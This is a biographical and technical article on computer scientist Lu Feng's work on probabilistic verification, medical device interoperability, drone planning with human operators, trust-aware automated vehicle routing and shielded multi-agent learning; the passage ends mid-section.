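# Lu Feng: from an Oxford doctorate in probabilistic verification to the University of Virginia

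## Education and the Oxford doctorate, 2007 to 2013

Lu Feng is a computer scientist who works on the safety and trustworthiness of robots, automated vehicles and medical devices. According to her University of Virginia page, *Lu Feng*, she is an Associate Professor in the university's departments of Computer Science and of Systems and Information Engineering.

Feng earned a B.Eng. in Information Engineering from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. She then took an M.Phil. in Computer Speech, Text and Internet Technology at Cambridge and a D.Phil. (Oxford's name for a Ph.D.) in computer science, according to MIT's short biography *Lu Feng* (2015). At Oxford she belonged to Trinity College, and Marta Kwiatkowska supervised her. Academia Europaea credits Kwiatkowska with leading the development of probabilistic methods in verification (*Marta Kwiatkowska*).

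Scholarships paid for much of Feng's education. Her *Honors and Awards* lists a Cambridge Trust Scholarship in 2007 and a doctoral scholarship in 2008 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the British public funder. Oxford's *Lu Feng shortlisted for the UK ICT Pioneers Competition* describes her funding as a studentship from the Large-Scale Complex IT Systems initiative. EPSRC also funded that initiative, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same money. The competition was for British Ph.D. students whose research had practical promise, and in 2011 she was one of four students shortlisted for its "Technology Everywhere" prize. Oxford's *Doctoral student wins prestigious Postdoctoral Fellowship in Studying Complex Systems* announced in October 2012 that she had won the McDonnell fellowship that supported her next post.

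Sources give different dates for the doctorate. The thesis, *On Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, is dated March 2013 on its title page. Feng's Oxford research group lists it under October 2013, and the university's archive gives 2014 as the publication date of its copy. Feng herself gives 2014 in the PRECISE Center's *Alumni Spotlight*, as does the dblp bibliography in *Lu Feng 0001*, the entry that distinguishes her from at least four namesakes. The dates are consistent if she submitted the thesis in March 2013, deposited a final version that October and received the degree in 2014, but this sequence is an inference.

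### Verification on a small model

At Oxford, Feng studied formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. She has since applied it mostly to cyber-physical systems, such as cars, insulin pumps and drones, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. These systems behave partly at random, because messages get lost and parts fail. Probabilistic model checking is a type of formal verification that computes the probability that a system with random behavior meets a requirement. A typical requirement is that the probability of an airbag failing to deploy in time is at most 0.0001.

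The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, a choice of actions in each state, and a probability for each outcome of an action. For example, a delivery robot that must reach its charging dock can be in one of three states, which are waiting, docked and crashed. While waiting, it can choose between two routes. The short route ends at the dock with probability 0.9 and in a crash with probability 0.1. The long route ends at the dock with probability 0.72 and in a crash with probability 0.03. With probability 0.25, the long route is blocked, and the robot returns to the waiting state and chooses again.

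If the robot always goes short, it docks with probability 0.9. If it always goes long, the probability x satisfies x = 0.72 + 0.25x, so x = 0.96. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all possible strategies (rules for choosing actions), which here are 0.9 and 0.96. Value iteration is one way to find the maximum. It starts from zero and repeatedly updates the estimate using the better of the two actions, giving 0.9, then 0.945, then 0.956, and approaching 0.96. The robot therefore docks with probability at least 0.9 whatever it chooses, but the same claim with 0.95 is false. PRISM, the tool Feng used throughout her doctorate, does these calculations for models with millions of states. David Parker, her main co-author at Oxford after Kwiatkowska, leads its development, according to his page, *David Parker*.

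Controller synthesis uses the same model to compute a rule for choosing actions so that the system meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is 0.95, the rule is "always take the long route". Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, usually without giving it the probabilities. If the robot were rewarded for docking, it would probably come to prefer the long route after enough attempts, but it would crash a number of times first. A finite number of attempts also gives only an estimate of 0.96, whereas the model checker gives a proof about the model.

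Suppose the short route's 0.9 is an average: the robot succeeds there with probability 0.99 on a dry floor and 0.81 on a wet one, and the two are equally likely. The floor doesn't affect the long route. A robot that can see the floor takes the short route when it is dry and the long route when it is wet, and docks with probability 0.975. If the robot cannot see the floor, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker has to estimate part of the state. If b is the estimated probability that the floor is dry, the short route succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.18b, which beats the long route's 0.96 only when b exceeds five sixths. Because b can take any value between 0 and 1, a model with a handful of states becomes one with infinitely many, which makes exact answers much harder to get.

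### The rule for two components

The thesis addresses the state explosion problem, which arises even when a system's state is fully visible. If one robot has three states, two robots together have nine, ten have 59,049 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The computation needed for model checking grows at least in proportion to the number of states, so a tool that handles each component instantly can fail on the combination.

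Assume-guarantee reasoning is one way round it. The verifier checks one component under an assumption about the others, and then checks that the others satisfy the assumption. Kwiatkowska, Parker and two colleagues had published a version for probabilistic systems in 2010, and Feng started from it. It covers probabilistic safety properties, which have the form "with probability at least p, no bad sequence of actions ever happens". It also works with probabilistic automata, a slight generalisation of MDPs in which components synchronise by taking actions with the same label. For components M1 and M2, an assumption A and a desired guarantee G, the rule has two premises:

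1. M1 satisfies A with probability at least pA, under every strategy.
2. Under every strategy for which A holds with probability at least pA, M2 satisfies G with probability at least pG.

If both premises are true, the combined system satisfies G with probability at least pG, and this can be shown without building the combined system. The second premise involves two probabilities at once, and a model checker can check it by solving a linear program.

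The running example in the Oxford papers has a controller, M1, that powers down a device, M2. When the controller detects a problem, it should send a warning and then a shutdown command, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. A device that gets no warning fails during shutdown with probability 0.1. The guarantee G is that the device never fails, and it should hold with probability at least 0.98. Let A be "a warning comes before any shutdown", with pA = 0.8. The controller satisfies A with probability exactly 0.8, so the first premise holds. The second holds because runs without a warning have a total probability of at most 0.2, and the device fails in a tenth of those, so the probability of failure is at most 0.02. The rule saves little in an example this small, since the automaton for A has three states and the controller only four. It saves more when an automaton with a few states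 can replace a component with millions.

### Learning the assumption

Assumptions for the rule had previously been written by hand, which took considerable effort. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) automated this step. It adapted an idea from non-probabilistic verification, where Corina Pasareanu and others had generated assumptions with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. Kwiatkowska arranged for Feng to visit Pasareanu at NASA's Ames Research Center. L* learns an unknown set of sequences by querying a "teacher" on whether particular sequences belong to the set and whether a proposed automaton describes the whole set correctly. In the 2010 method, the teacher is a probabilistic model checker.

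L* cannot handle probabilities, but it only has to learn A, because the model checker can find pA. Lowering pA makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder. So for any proposed A, the model checker can find the lowest pA at which the second premise holds and then test whether M1 satisfies A with at least that probability. The following example applies the method to the controller and the device, with a required probability of 0.98.

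1. L* submits short sequences, and the model checker runs each against the device alone. A lone warning does no harm. A shutdown without a warning makes the device fail with probability 0.1, above the permitted 0.02, so that sequence stays out of the assumption.
2. From these answers L* builds its first proposal, "shutdown never happens". The model checker computes that the device would be safe enough if this held with probability at least 0.8.
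3. The controller fails the test. It always sends the shutdown command eventually, so the proposal holds with probability 0. The counterexample is a single path (detect, warn, shutdown) with probability 0.8.
4. The path could point to a real fault in the system or only to a poor assumption. To find out, the model checker combines this one path with the device. The guarantee still holds, so the path is harmless, and "warn, shutdown" goes back to L* as a sequence that the assumption should allow.
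5. After more queries L* proposes "a warning comes before any shutdown". The device needs this with probability 0.8, the controller supplies 0.8, and the proof is complete.

With a required probability of 0.99, the loop starts with the same proposal but ends differently. The counterexample is now the path on which the controller skips the warning, which has probability 0.2. Combined with the device, this path produces a failure with probability 0.02, above the limit of 0.01. The fault is therefore real, and the method reports that the property is false.

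Larger examples can be harder because refuting "failure has probability at most 0.02" can take a set of runs whose probabilities add up to more than 0.02, whereas in ordinary model checking one bad run is enough to refute a property. It may be unclear which runs the assumption should exclude, since several runs may violate the property only in combination. The teacher's answers are therefore heuristic. A poor answer can misdirect the search but cannot produce a false proof, because the method reports success only after checking both premises.

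The more serious weakness is that the rule is incomplete. A property can be true of the combined system even when no assumption of the permitted kind proves it. Feng constructs an example in the thesis, in which two parts of a communication channel keep inputs and outputs in the right order with probability at least 0.82. The search fails to find an assumption that would prove this, so the method reports only that the true value lies between 0.8 and 0.82. A circular version of the rule, with one assumption about each part, does prove the property.

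### Where it helped and where it did not

A year later the same three authors published an invited paper with more experiments, *Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning* (2011). Its new case study was a module from the flight software of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers that controls programs' access to shared resources. Communicating has priority over driving, so the module sometimes has to withdraw permission to drive, and in the model the message withdrawing it occasionally gets lost. The property to check was that the rover never has permission to communicate and drive at the same time.

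The table gives a selection of results from that paper. All times come from one PC with 2 GB of memory.

| Case | States in the two components | States in the largest learned assumption | Learning method | PRISM on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server, 7 clients, one faulty | 4,733 and 64 | 9 | 484.6 s | 0.08 s |
| Sensor network, 3 sensors | 42 and 10,662 | 3 | 4.6 s | 2.01 s |
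| Consensus protocol, 2 processes, 4 rounds | 573 and 431,649 | 12 | 413.2 s | 2.59 s |
| Consensus protocol, 2 processes, 3 rounds | 391 and 3,217 | 6 | 24.2 s | 108.1 s |
| Consensus protocol, 3 processes, 3 rounds | 8,843 and 38,193 | 11 | 438.9 s | over 24 hours |
| Mars rover, 3 programs, 2 resources | 16,759 and 171 | 4 | 210.5 s | 0.42 s |
| Mars rover, 4 programs, 5 resources | 7,949,992 and 6,485,603 | 4 | 122.9 s | out of memory |
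| Mars rover, 5 programs, 5 resources | 265,559,722 and 17,579,131 | 4 | 3,903.4 s | out of memory |

The assumptions are strikingly small, but the running times are much less favourable. With the two-component rule and L*, the learning method was faster than PRISM in only 2 of 15 cases, both of them consensus protocols, and on the client-server model it was about 6,000 times slower. Feng and colleagues answer that they were comparing a prototype with a highly optimised tool, and that they wanted to find out whether a machine could generate good assumptions at all. That seems partly fair, but some of the slowness comes from the method itself, since every query L* submits requires another model-checking run.

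The last two rows are the best evidence for the approach. In both, the two-component rule also ran out of memory, because the half of the system containing all the user programs was too big. The authors switched to a rule for any number of components, which passes a chain of assumptions from each component to the next, and verified systems that PRISM could not. The largest version of the rover module they checked had 5 programs and 5 resources, compared with 11 programs and 15 resources in the real one.

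### The other two frameworks

The work described so far makes up the first of the thesis's three frameworks. Feng credits the original rules to Kwiatkowska, Parker and their colleagues, and the treatment of probabilistic counterexamples to Parker. She writes that she developed the learning method with Parker and did the implementation and experiments herself, with some help from him on the case studies.

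The second framework, which first appeared in Feng, Han and colleagues (2011), *Learning-based Compositional Verification for Synchronous Probabilistic Systems*, was meant to fix this incompleteness. Its assumptions are automata with probabilities on their transitions. They are expressive enough for a component to serve as its own assumption, so a proof always exists when the property is true. However, the method covers only systems that leave no free choices once their components are combined. It must also check whether an assumption covers everything a component can do, which is an undecidable problem, meaning that no algorithm settles every instance. Feng wrote a procedure for this check that gives correct answers when it stops but may run forever. In the thesis's experiments, one instance of a file-transfer protocol never finished, which she traced to rounding errors. A model with four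 clients took 3,155.5 seconds, compared with about a quarter of a second for PRISM.

In the third framework she encoded both components and assumptions as Boolean formulas, with intervals in place of exact probabilities. The formulas for the learned assumptions were far shorter than those for the components, in one case 202 clauses against 25,637. But no practical tool could check probabilistic properties on such formulas directly, so she had to convert them into decision diagrams, the compressed graphs that PRISM uses. In that form the assumptions were about as large as the components.

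The thesis's abstract is frank about all this: the approaches help to automate verification but "may suffer from high computational complexity or even undecidability".

### Weighted assumptions

He, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Weighted Assumptions for Compositional Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, later attributed the incompleteness of the first rule to its assumptions, which are ordinary automata and so cannot express probabilistic behaviour in general. They knew of no exact algorithm for learning an MDP from queries, so they used weighted assumptions, in which each transition carries a number between 0 and 1 and the numbers leaving a state need not add up to 1. The only condition is that each weight be at least as large as the matching probability in the component. Every MDP is a weighted assumption, so the component can always serve as its own assumption, which makes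 the rule complete. A variant of L* can learn the weights.

In their small example, the probability that both nodes fail should be at most 0.01. The first proposed assumption gives every transition of the first node the weight 1. One path to failure then has weight 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.08, which exceeds the limit. In the real system the same path has probability 0.64 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0064, so the apparent violation is false. The learner then receives one of the overweighted transitions to correct.

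He and colleagues report that their tool was faster than PRISM's decision-diagram engine in 40 of 45 cases, a much better record than the Oxford prototype's, though on a mostly different set of models. The tool did best where the property was false or held by a wide margin. It saved less time on a wireless network protocol where the property was true but close to its limit, and in one case it took 42% longer than PRISM. It was faster than PRISM's hybrid engine on some models and slower on others, including the consensus protocol. Their method always terminates, unlike Feng's second framework, and it allows the free choices that hers had to exclude.

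## Postdoctoral work at the University of Pennsylvania, 2013 to 2016

Feng's next post was at the University of Pennsylvania's PRECISE Center, where Insup Lee advised her. In *Welcome to PRECISE!*, Lee, the center's director, writes that it was founded in September 2008 and brings electrical engineers and computer scientists together to study cyber-physical systems, including autonomous vehicles, medical devices and energy-efficient buildings.

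A James S. McDonnell Foundation fellowship in the study of complex systems paid for part of her work. The fellowship was worth $200,000 in total, and winners received a letter of intent to fund them, which they could use to negotiate with possible hosts before finishing their doctorates (Vertes, 2013). The foundation awarded ten of these fellowships a year worldwide. Feng was the only successful applicant from the UK in her round, according to the University of Oxford.

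Feng told the PRECISE Center that she worked there with Oleg Sokolsky and Linh T.X. Phan. Her work included a large National Science Foundation (NSF) project on medical cyber-physical systems and an NSF-Intel partnership on the security of cyber-physical systems. She also gave guest lectures in a course on embedded software for life-critical applications. dblp lists one paper she wrote with Phan, published in 2015 with BaekGyu Kim as first author. It is about timing, which matters because a model of a device's software can leave out the delays of the hardware that runs it.

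### Medical devices that nobody has tested together

During some operations a surgeon uses a laser near a patient's airway while a ventilator supplies oxygen, which can start a fire. In Feng, King and colleagues' slides *Assuring Medical Device Interoperability* (2015), the staff follow two rules. If the laser is on, the oxygen must be off, and if the patient's blood oxygen saturation falls below 95%, the oxygen must be on, so the laser must be off whenever saturation is below 95%. In most hospitals people had to enforce such rules themselves because the devices did not communicate, but a network could enforce them automatically.

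Nobody is responsible for testing the whole system. An aircraft manufacturer assembles and tests an aircraft before delivering it, but hospital staff would connect devices from several makers at the bedside without expert knowledge of how they interact. Testing each device separately is not enough, because the danger comes from combining them.

US regulation at the time required a separate clearance for each combination of devices. Three models of oxygen sensor and three of infusion pump would need nine clearances, and ten of each would need a hundred. If each device instead needed clearance only against a shared interface specification, the numbers would fall to six and twenty. Someone would still have to show, once, that any sensor and pump meeting the specification are safe together.

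Feng and colleagues propose dividing the work between three parties. An app developer writes the logic for a clinical scenario and lists the devices it needs. Each device maker supplies a formal description of what the device does. A platform runs the app, delivers messages on time and refuses incompatible devices. The safety argument then has three steps:

1. The developer proves that the model of the app, combined with the device descriptions and a model of the environment, meets the safety requirement.
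2. The developer argues that these models are adequate for the intended use.
3. The developer argues that any approved platform gives the app enough support.

One example connects a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, to a pump that gives painkillers when the patient asks for them. Too much of some painkillers suppresses breathing, so a controller reads the oximeter and signals the pump when to stop. The design specifies 50 milliseconds for the message to the controller and 100 for the message to the pump.

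The method resembles the assume-guarantee reasoning in Feng's thesis, with the interface description serving as the assumption. The proof holds only if every device behaves as described and the platform works as specified. A sensor that slips off a finger but keeps sending plausible readings would violate the first condition without breaking any compatibility rule. The slides describe prototype software but give no results from hospital use.

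Andrew King, a Penn colleague, was first author of most of the papers behind this approach. He, Feng, Sokolsky and Lee published two in 2013, one of them on a device specification language that allows for alternative implementations. *Towards Assurance for Plug & Play Medical Systems* (King, Feng and colleagues, 2015) presented the platform approach with a reusable pattern for the safety argument.

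### How patients use insulin pumps

A proof about a bedside system can treat the patient as part of the environment. This is harder with an insulin pump, because the user decides when to eat and how much insulin to take. In *A Data-Driven Behavior Modeling and Analysis Framework for Diabetic Patients* (2015), by Chen, Feng and colleagues, the pumps calculated a dose from the carbohydrates the patient entered, but the patient had to approve or change it.

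The researchers collected pump records and glucose readings from 55 adults with type 1 diabetes at Penn's diabetes center, covering an average of 30.6 days per patient. They described each patient's behaviour in three parts, which they called "Eat, Trust, and Correct": when and how much patients ate, how often they followed the recommended dose, and how often they took extra insulin between meals. The researchers then used k-means clustering to group patients with similar habits, and found three eating patterns, four trust patterns and three correction patterns.

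The trust patterns were as follows. The numbers of patients follow from the frequencies that Chen and colleagues report.

| Trust pattern | Raises the dose | Follows it | Lowers it | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5% | 92% | 3% | 38 |
| T2 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 2 |
| T3 | 21% | 75% | 4% | 12 |
| T4 | 7% | 63% | 30% | 3 |

The three parts allow 36 combinations, of which 18 occurred. More than half the patients usually accepted the recommended dose and rarely took extra insulin.

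To find out how habits affect blood sugar, the team turned each behaviour pattern into a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices left open. They fitted standard equations for glucose and insulin to each patient's records. PRISM, the model checker from Feng's doctorate, then computed the expected share of glucose readings that were too low (below 70 mg/dL) or too high (above 180 mg/dL). The team could repeat the calculation using the equations fitted to one patient and the habits of another.

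The results cover two patients. The first usually raised the recommended dose, and 6.93% of the simulated readings were too low. If this patient followed the recommendations instead, that figure would fall to 0.02%, while the share of high readings would rise from 8.43% to 10.33%. Very low blood sugar can kill quickly, so the change looks worthwhile. The second patient already followed the recommendations, and 43.92% of readings were too high. Changing all three habits, including by taking more insulin than the pump recommended, would reduce this to 32.56%. Exceeding the recommended dose was therefore harmful to the first patient but apparently useful to the second.

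These numbers are more trustworthy when the predicted effect is large. On average, the fitted equations were off by 1 percentage point for a patient's share of low readings and by 5 points for high readings. The first patient's predicted improvement is well outside that error. Changing only the second patient's eating pattern would have lowered the share of high readings by 2.3 points, which is within the error, although some of the error may cancel when two predictions from the same model are compared. The pattern of usually raising the dose also comes from just two people. No patient actually changed habits, so the study did not observe the benefits it predicts.

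### Drones with human operators

In the insulin study, the researchers predicted the effects of people's habits. In her main paper on drones, Feng went further and computed a plan for the machine that takes its operator's habits into account. She wrote the paper with Clemens Wiltsche of Oxford, Laura Humphrey of the Air Force Research Laboratory and Ufuk Topcu, then at Penn. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) cites the case of a Global Hawk drone whose operator ordered it to taxi at 6 knots. Its mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway and crashed.

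In their scenario, a drone flies a surveillance mission over a road network with six waypoints. It flies itself most of the time. The operator steers the camera and decides at each waypoint whether the image is good enough or the drone must circle again. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

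Three traits of the operator affect the chance of a good image:

- **Proficiency** sets the starting probability of success, so a better operator has higher values.
- **Workload** is low or high with equal probability, and high workload lowers the chance of success.
- **Fatigue** begins after the operator has done T camera tasks, and multiplies the chance of success by a factor f.

In the main settings, a fresh operator succeeds with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint. With f = 0.7, these probabilities fall to 0.63 and 0.56 for a tired operator, who needs about 1.7 attempts. Each extra attempt requires another circle, which takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per waypoint, while flying between neighbouring points on the map takes 60. This probably explains why fatigue had a modest effect on the results and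 the operator's choice of roads had the largest.

The drone's model is an MDP with 63 states, which represent the six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points along the roads. The operator's model is fully probabilistic, with a fixed probability for each road at a checkpoint. If those choices were left open, the solver would always make them in the drone's favour, as though the drone controlled the operator. The two models synchronise on the actions "loiter" and "fly", and their combination has about 60,000 states. PRISM uses the combined model to synthesise a strategy for the drone, which covers every route choice the operator does not make.

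The best route for a drone can depend on its operator. In one mission, the drone starts at waypoint 1 and must visit waypoints 2 and 6 using as little fuel as possible. If the operator always avoids restricted zones, the drone should visit waypoint 6 first, return the same way and then go to waypoint 2, which uses 8 units of fuel. If the operator tends to fly through the zones, the drone should visit waypoint 2 first, which uses 5 units but takes it across a restricted zone.

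The method can also show an operator how much longer a safer plan takes. With the main settings, the fastest plan for those three waypoints takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones entirely takes at least 1,040 time units. The operator can pick any achievable combination of time and risk, and the software computes a plan for it.

All of this requires probabilities for the operator's choices, which may be unavailable. The second half of the paper therefore treats the mission as a game in which the drone must do well whatever roads and angles the operator picks. Feng and her coauthors don't think operators are hostile, but they have to allow for bad choices because the plan assumes nothing about what operators will choose. The game would let an operator send the drone round the same loop forever, so the paper adds a probability that the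 operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. When that probability is zero, the three-waypoint mission takes about 3,500 time units in the worst case.

A compromise is to specify a range of possible behaviour, which the paper calls an admissible operating region. It contains every set of choice probabilities that the plan must cope with. The first model is a region with a single point, and the unrestricted game is the largest possible region. A larger region gives a safer plan but worse expected performance.

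### What the guarantee depends on

If the operator's real behaviour falls outside the region, the guarantee no longer applies. The drone can still follow its plan, but the computed time and risk may be wrong, and another plan may be better. Even the game protects only against unexpected choices of road and angle. It uses fixed numbers for proficiency, workload, fatigue and delegation, so if an operator tires sooner than the model predicts, the mission can take longer than the computed worst case.

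The case study cannot show how serious such errors would be, because Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They state that they used "fictional numbers", chosen to fit general trends in research on human performance. These numbers seem adequate for demonstrating the method, which was their aim, but they are not evidence about how any real crew would perform.

The main change from Feng's doctorate was that some of the components at Penn were people. In the Oxford work, every component was software or hardware with a model, and the model checker could test whether a component satisfied the assumption made about it. Feng and her co-authors suggest stating requirements in the form "if the operator behaves like this, the mission will go like that", which is close to the second premise of the Oxford rule. But no model checker can establish the first premise, that the operator does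 behave like this. They propose building libraries of operator models from training logs and experiments, which can give evidence for or against it.

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016) published a journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*. *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, on the PRISM website, presents the models as a case study.

### Diagnostic information for people

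When a computer-generated plan fails a requirement, the operator needs to know what is wrong. A model checker can supply a counterexample, but the counterexample may contain too many paths for a person to follow. Feng, Humphrey, Lee and Topcu (2016) addressed this problem in *Human-interpretable diagnostic information for robotic planning systems*, which began Feng's work on explanation.

*Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) evidently refers to this paper when it describes counterexamples for drone missions organised as a sequence of "plays". Each play captures a high-level objective of the mission, so the operator can follow the failure in terms of those objectives without tracing individual states. By 2018 Feng and her co-authors thought these counterexamples were still harder to understand than ordinary sentences,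 which they went on to generate.

### Recognition in 2015

Feng lists two awards for 2015. She was selected for Rising Stars in EECS, a workshop for women considering academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science, and received a Young Researcher Fellowship from N2Women, a network for women who research computer networking and communications. Her research statement for Rising Stars mentioned two projects then under way, one on human factors in security and one on recognising the operator of a surgical robot by touch.

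## First years on the Virginia faculty, 2017 to 2021

Feng joined the University of Virginia in January 2017 as a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science, with a secondary appointment in systems and information engineering, according to the PRECISE Center. She worked in the Link Lab, which the engineering school was setting up for research on cyber-physical systems. The lab had no space of its own yet, but the Cavalier Daily's *Engineering smart houses, driverless cars* (2017) reported that month that construction would take place within the year. The lab opened in February 2018 on the top floor of Olsson Hall, with $4.8 million from the university and more than 30 faculty members and 100 graduate students, as Mather reported in *What's in UVA's New Link Lab?* (2018).

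The department that holds Feng's secondary appointment has changed its name twice. In November 2018 the school merged systems engineering with civil and environmental engineering to form the Department of Engineering Systems and Environment (UVA Engineering, 2018). McManamay writes that by September 2022 the faculty had voted to split the merged department. Feng's title now refers to Systems and Information Engineering again.

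The University of Maryland announced a talk by Feng, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), on three areas of her recent work: people's trust in automated vehicles, safe learning by groups of robots, and the monitoring of smart cities.

The smart-city work began in her first year, with Meiyi Ma and John Stankovic, the computer scientist who directed the Link Lab when it opened. They wanted a city to be able to check, while its systems are running, whether it is meeting its own requirements. These often concern areas as well as times, such as a requirement that average noise within a kilometre of every school stay below a limit during school hours. *SaSTL* (2019), written with Ezio Bartocci and Eli Lifland, presents a formal language they designed for such requirements. The language extends signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on measurements that change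 over time, so that a requirement can refer to totals or averages over an area. The same five people described a monitoring system in *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* (2021). dblp also lists papers on resolving conflicts between city services and on monitoring predictions, which could warn a city before it breaks a requirement.

### Grants and awards

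In 2018 the NSF gave Feng a Research Initiation Initiative (CRII) grant for a project on trust in automated vehicles. Feng set out to measure trust and model how it changes, to express requirements about trust formally so that they could be verified, and to find ways to explain decisions that depend on trust.

Feng began by working with Inki Kim, a human factors engineer in the Link Lab. UVA Today's *How Much Would You Trust an Autonomous Vehicle?* describes their plan to put people in a driving simulator, and eventually in a real automated car, while sensors recorded their brain signals, eye movements, heart rate and perspiration. Feng told UVA Today that safety was the biggest issue, and that without it people "will under-trust, and just won't buy autonomous cars".

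In 2020, Feng received an NSF CAREER award, a grant for faculty early in their careers (number 1942836, with a performance period from 15 June 2020 to 31 May 2025). The project covers "human-cyber-physical systems", such as self-driving cars that occasionally need the driver and industrial robots that work beside people. Feng wrote in *CAREER* that formal methods for these systems were still at an early stage. She proposed to model the machine and the person together, allowing for uncertainty about what people do, intend and prefer. The project continued her drone work at Penn, where she had the method but no data from real operators.

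When the university announced the award in April 2020, Feng described establishing that self-driving cars are safe as "the most pressing bottleneck", both for winning over buyers and for gaining public support for rules that would let the cars use highways. Bahorsky and Mather (2020) add in *UVA Science and Engineering Faculty Win Eight NSF CAREER Awards* that public trust had dropped after several fatal accidents in 2018.

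Feng also lists a CRCF Eminent Researcher Award for 2017, two awards from the engineering school for innovation in research and education in 2018, and a university research award in 2020. Also in 2020, she and a team led by her doctoral student Josephine Lamp won a prize in a heart failure challenge run by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the National Institutes of Health. The team's tool uses measurements from a patient with advanced heart failure to calculate a risk score for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A score of 1 means a chance below 10% and a score of 5 a chance above 40%, according to NHLBI's *Heart Failure Challenge*. The institute chose five winners and awarded each up to $50,000, UVA Engineering reported.

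### Planning a route around the driver's trust

In 2021 Feng listed a route planner among the results of the CRII project. Drivers who distrust an automated car take over from it more often, and their trust changes during a journey, so a planner could choose roads partly for their effect on trust. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea. Shili Sheng and Erfan Pakdamanian worked with Feng at Virginia, and Kyungtae Han, Ziran Wang and John Lenneman were at Toyota Motor North America. David Parker, her co-author from Oxford, joined them for the extended version, published in 2022.

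In their example, a car drives from A to K on a small map. Each road has at most one incident, which can be a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The driver may take over before an incident. The planner can observe the car's position and the type of incident but not the driver's trust, so the team used a POMDP with trust as the hidden part of the state. Ratings from 1 to 7 give the planner imperfect information about trust.

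The planner earns 3 points when the car handles a pedestrian by itself, 2 for an obstacle and 1 for a truck. It earns 5 for an empty road and nothing when the driver takes over. It loses 9 points for a failure with a pedestrian and 6 for a failure with an obstacle.

To find out how trust changes, the team recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant watched videos of nine incidents, three of each type, in random order. Before each incident was resolved, they said whether they would take over, and the next video showed either the car or a human driver dealing with it. They then answered four questions about the car, such as how far they could count on it to do its job, and the team averaged the answers into a trust rating.

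The model fitted to these data is linear, with noise. If trust before an incident is u, average trust afterwards is αu + β, with separate values of α and β for each combination of incident and takeover decision. The model also treats each rating as a noisy measurement of the person's real trust. Trust tended to rise when participants left the car in control, and to stay the same or fall when they took over.

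Another model predicts takeovers from the driver's belief, b, that the car will cope, which depends on trust. The probability of leaving the car in control is S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When the incident involves a pedestrian, b = 0.9 gives S(1.8), or about 0.86, while b = 0.75 gives S(0), or 0.5. A fairly small loss of confidence can therefore make a takeover much more likely. The team also fitted a "trust-free" model, in which b is fixed for each type of incident, and it matched the participants' decisions less well (a log-likelihood of −446.83, against −359.37).

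The two takeover models led to different routes:

- **Trust-based:** truck, empty road, obstacle, pedestrian.
- **Trust-free:** pedestrian, empty road, obstacle, truck.

The trust-based route leaves the hardest incident until the driver has seen the car handle easier ones. Both routes earn 11 points if the driver never takes over, so any difference in score comes from takeovers.

The team tested both routes on a driving simulator with a moving platform. They recruited 22 people from the university community, with an average age of 23.7, and randomly assigned 11 to each route. Drivers on the trust-based route took over less often and earned higher scores, a difference significant at the 1% level (F(1,20) = 9.14). Their trust rose during the first two roads and fell during the last two. On the other route, trust dropped sharply at the pedestrian and recovered slowly. Drivers on the trust-based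 route also found their route easier and had fewer concerns about the car, although both groups were roughly neutral about whether their route was dangerous.

This is good evidence that the order of incidents matters, but weaker evidence for the size of the benefit. If takeovers don't depend on trust, order doesn't affect the expected score, so the trust-free planner scored its own route and the trust-based one equally. The experiment therefore compared a favourable order with one that happened to be unfavourable, and the gain over a typical route could be smaller. The takeover formula also fits the simulator results poorly for trucks. It gives at least a 27% chance of a takeover even when the driver is certain the car will cope, but none of the 22 drivers took over for a truck.

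A more serious gap is that the car never failed, because the university's ethics rules kept crashes and near-crashes out of the videos. The team therefore had no data on how trust falls after a failure. A driver who takes over less often may be in more danger if the car sometimes makes mistakes. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the map was small and that drivers differ, and they suggest modelling each driver's trust separately.

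The extended version treats trust as one goal among several. Using PRISM, the team found that the shortest route differed from the route that produced the most trust on arrival, and computed compromises between the two for a user to choose from.

### Shields for robots that learn together

The route planner works from a model built in advance, but agents trained by reinforcement learning may crash while they learn. Preventing crashes is harder in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in the same environment, because the safety of one agent's action depends on what the others do.

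A shield is a component that checks an agent's proposed actions against a safety requirement and replaces or blocks unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, for a single agent. Two of those colleagues, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, then worked with Feng on a version for several agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first method to guarantee safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Ingy ElSayed-Aly was at Virginia, and another co-author, Christopher Amato, was at Northeastern University.

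They compute a shield before learning starts, as follows:

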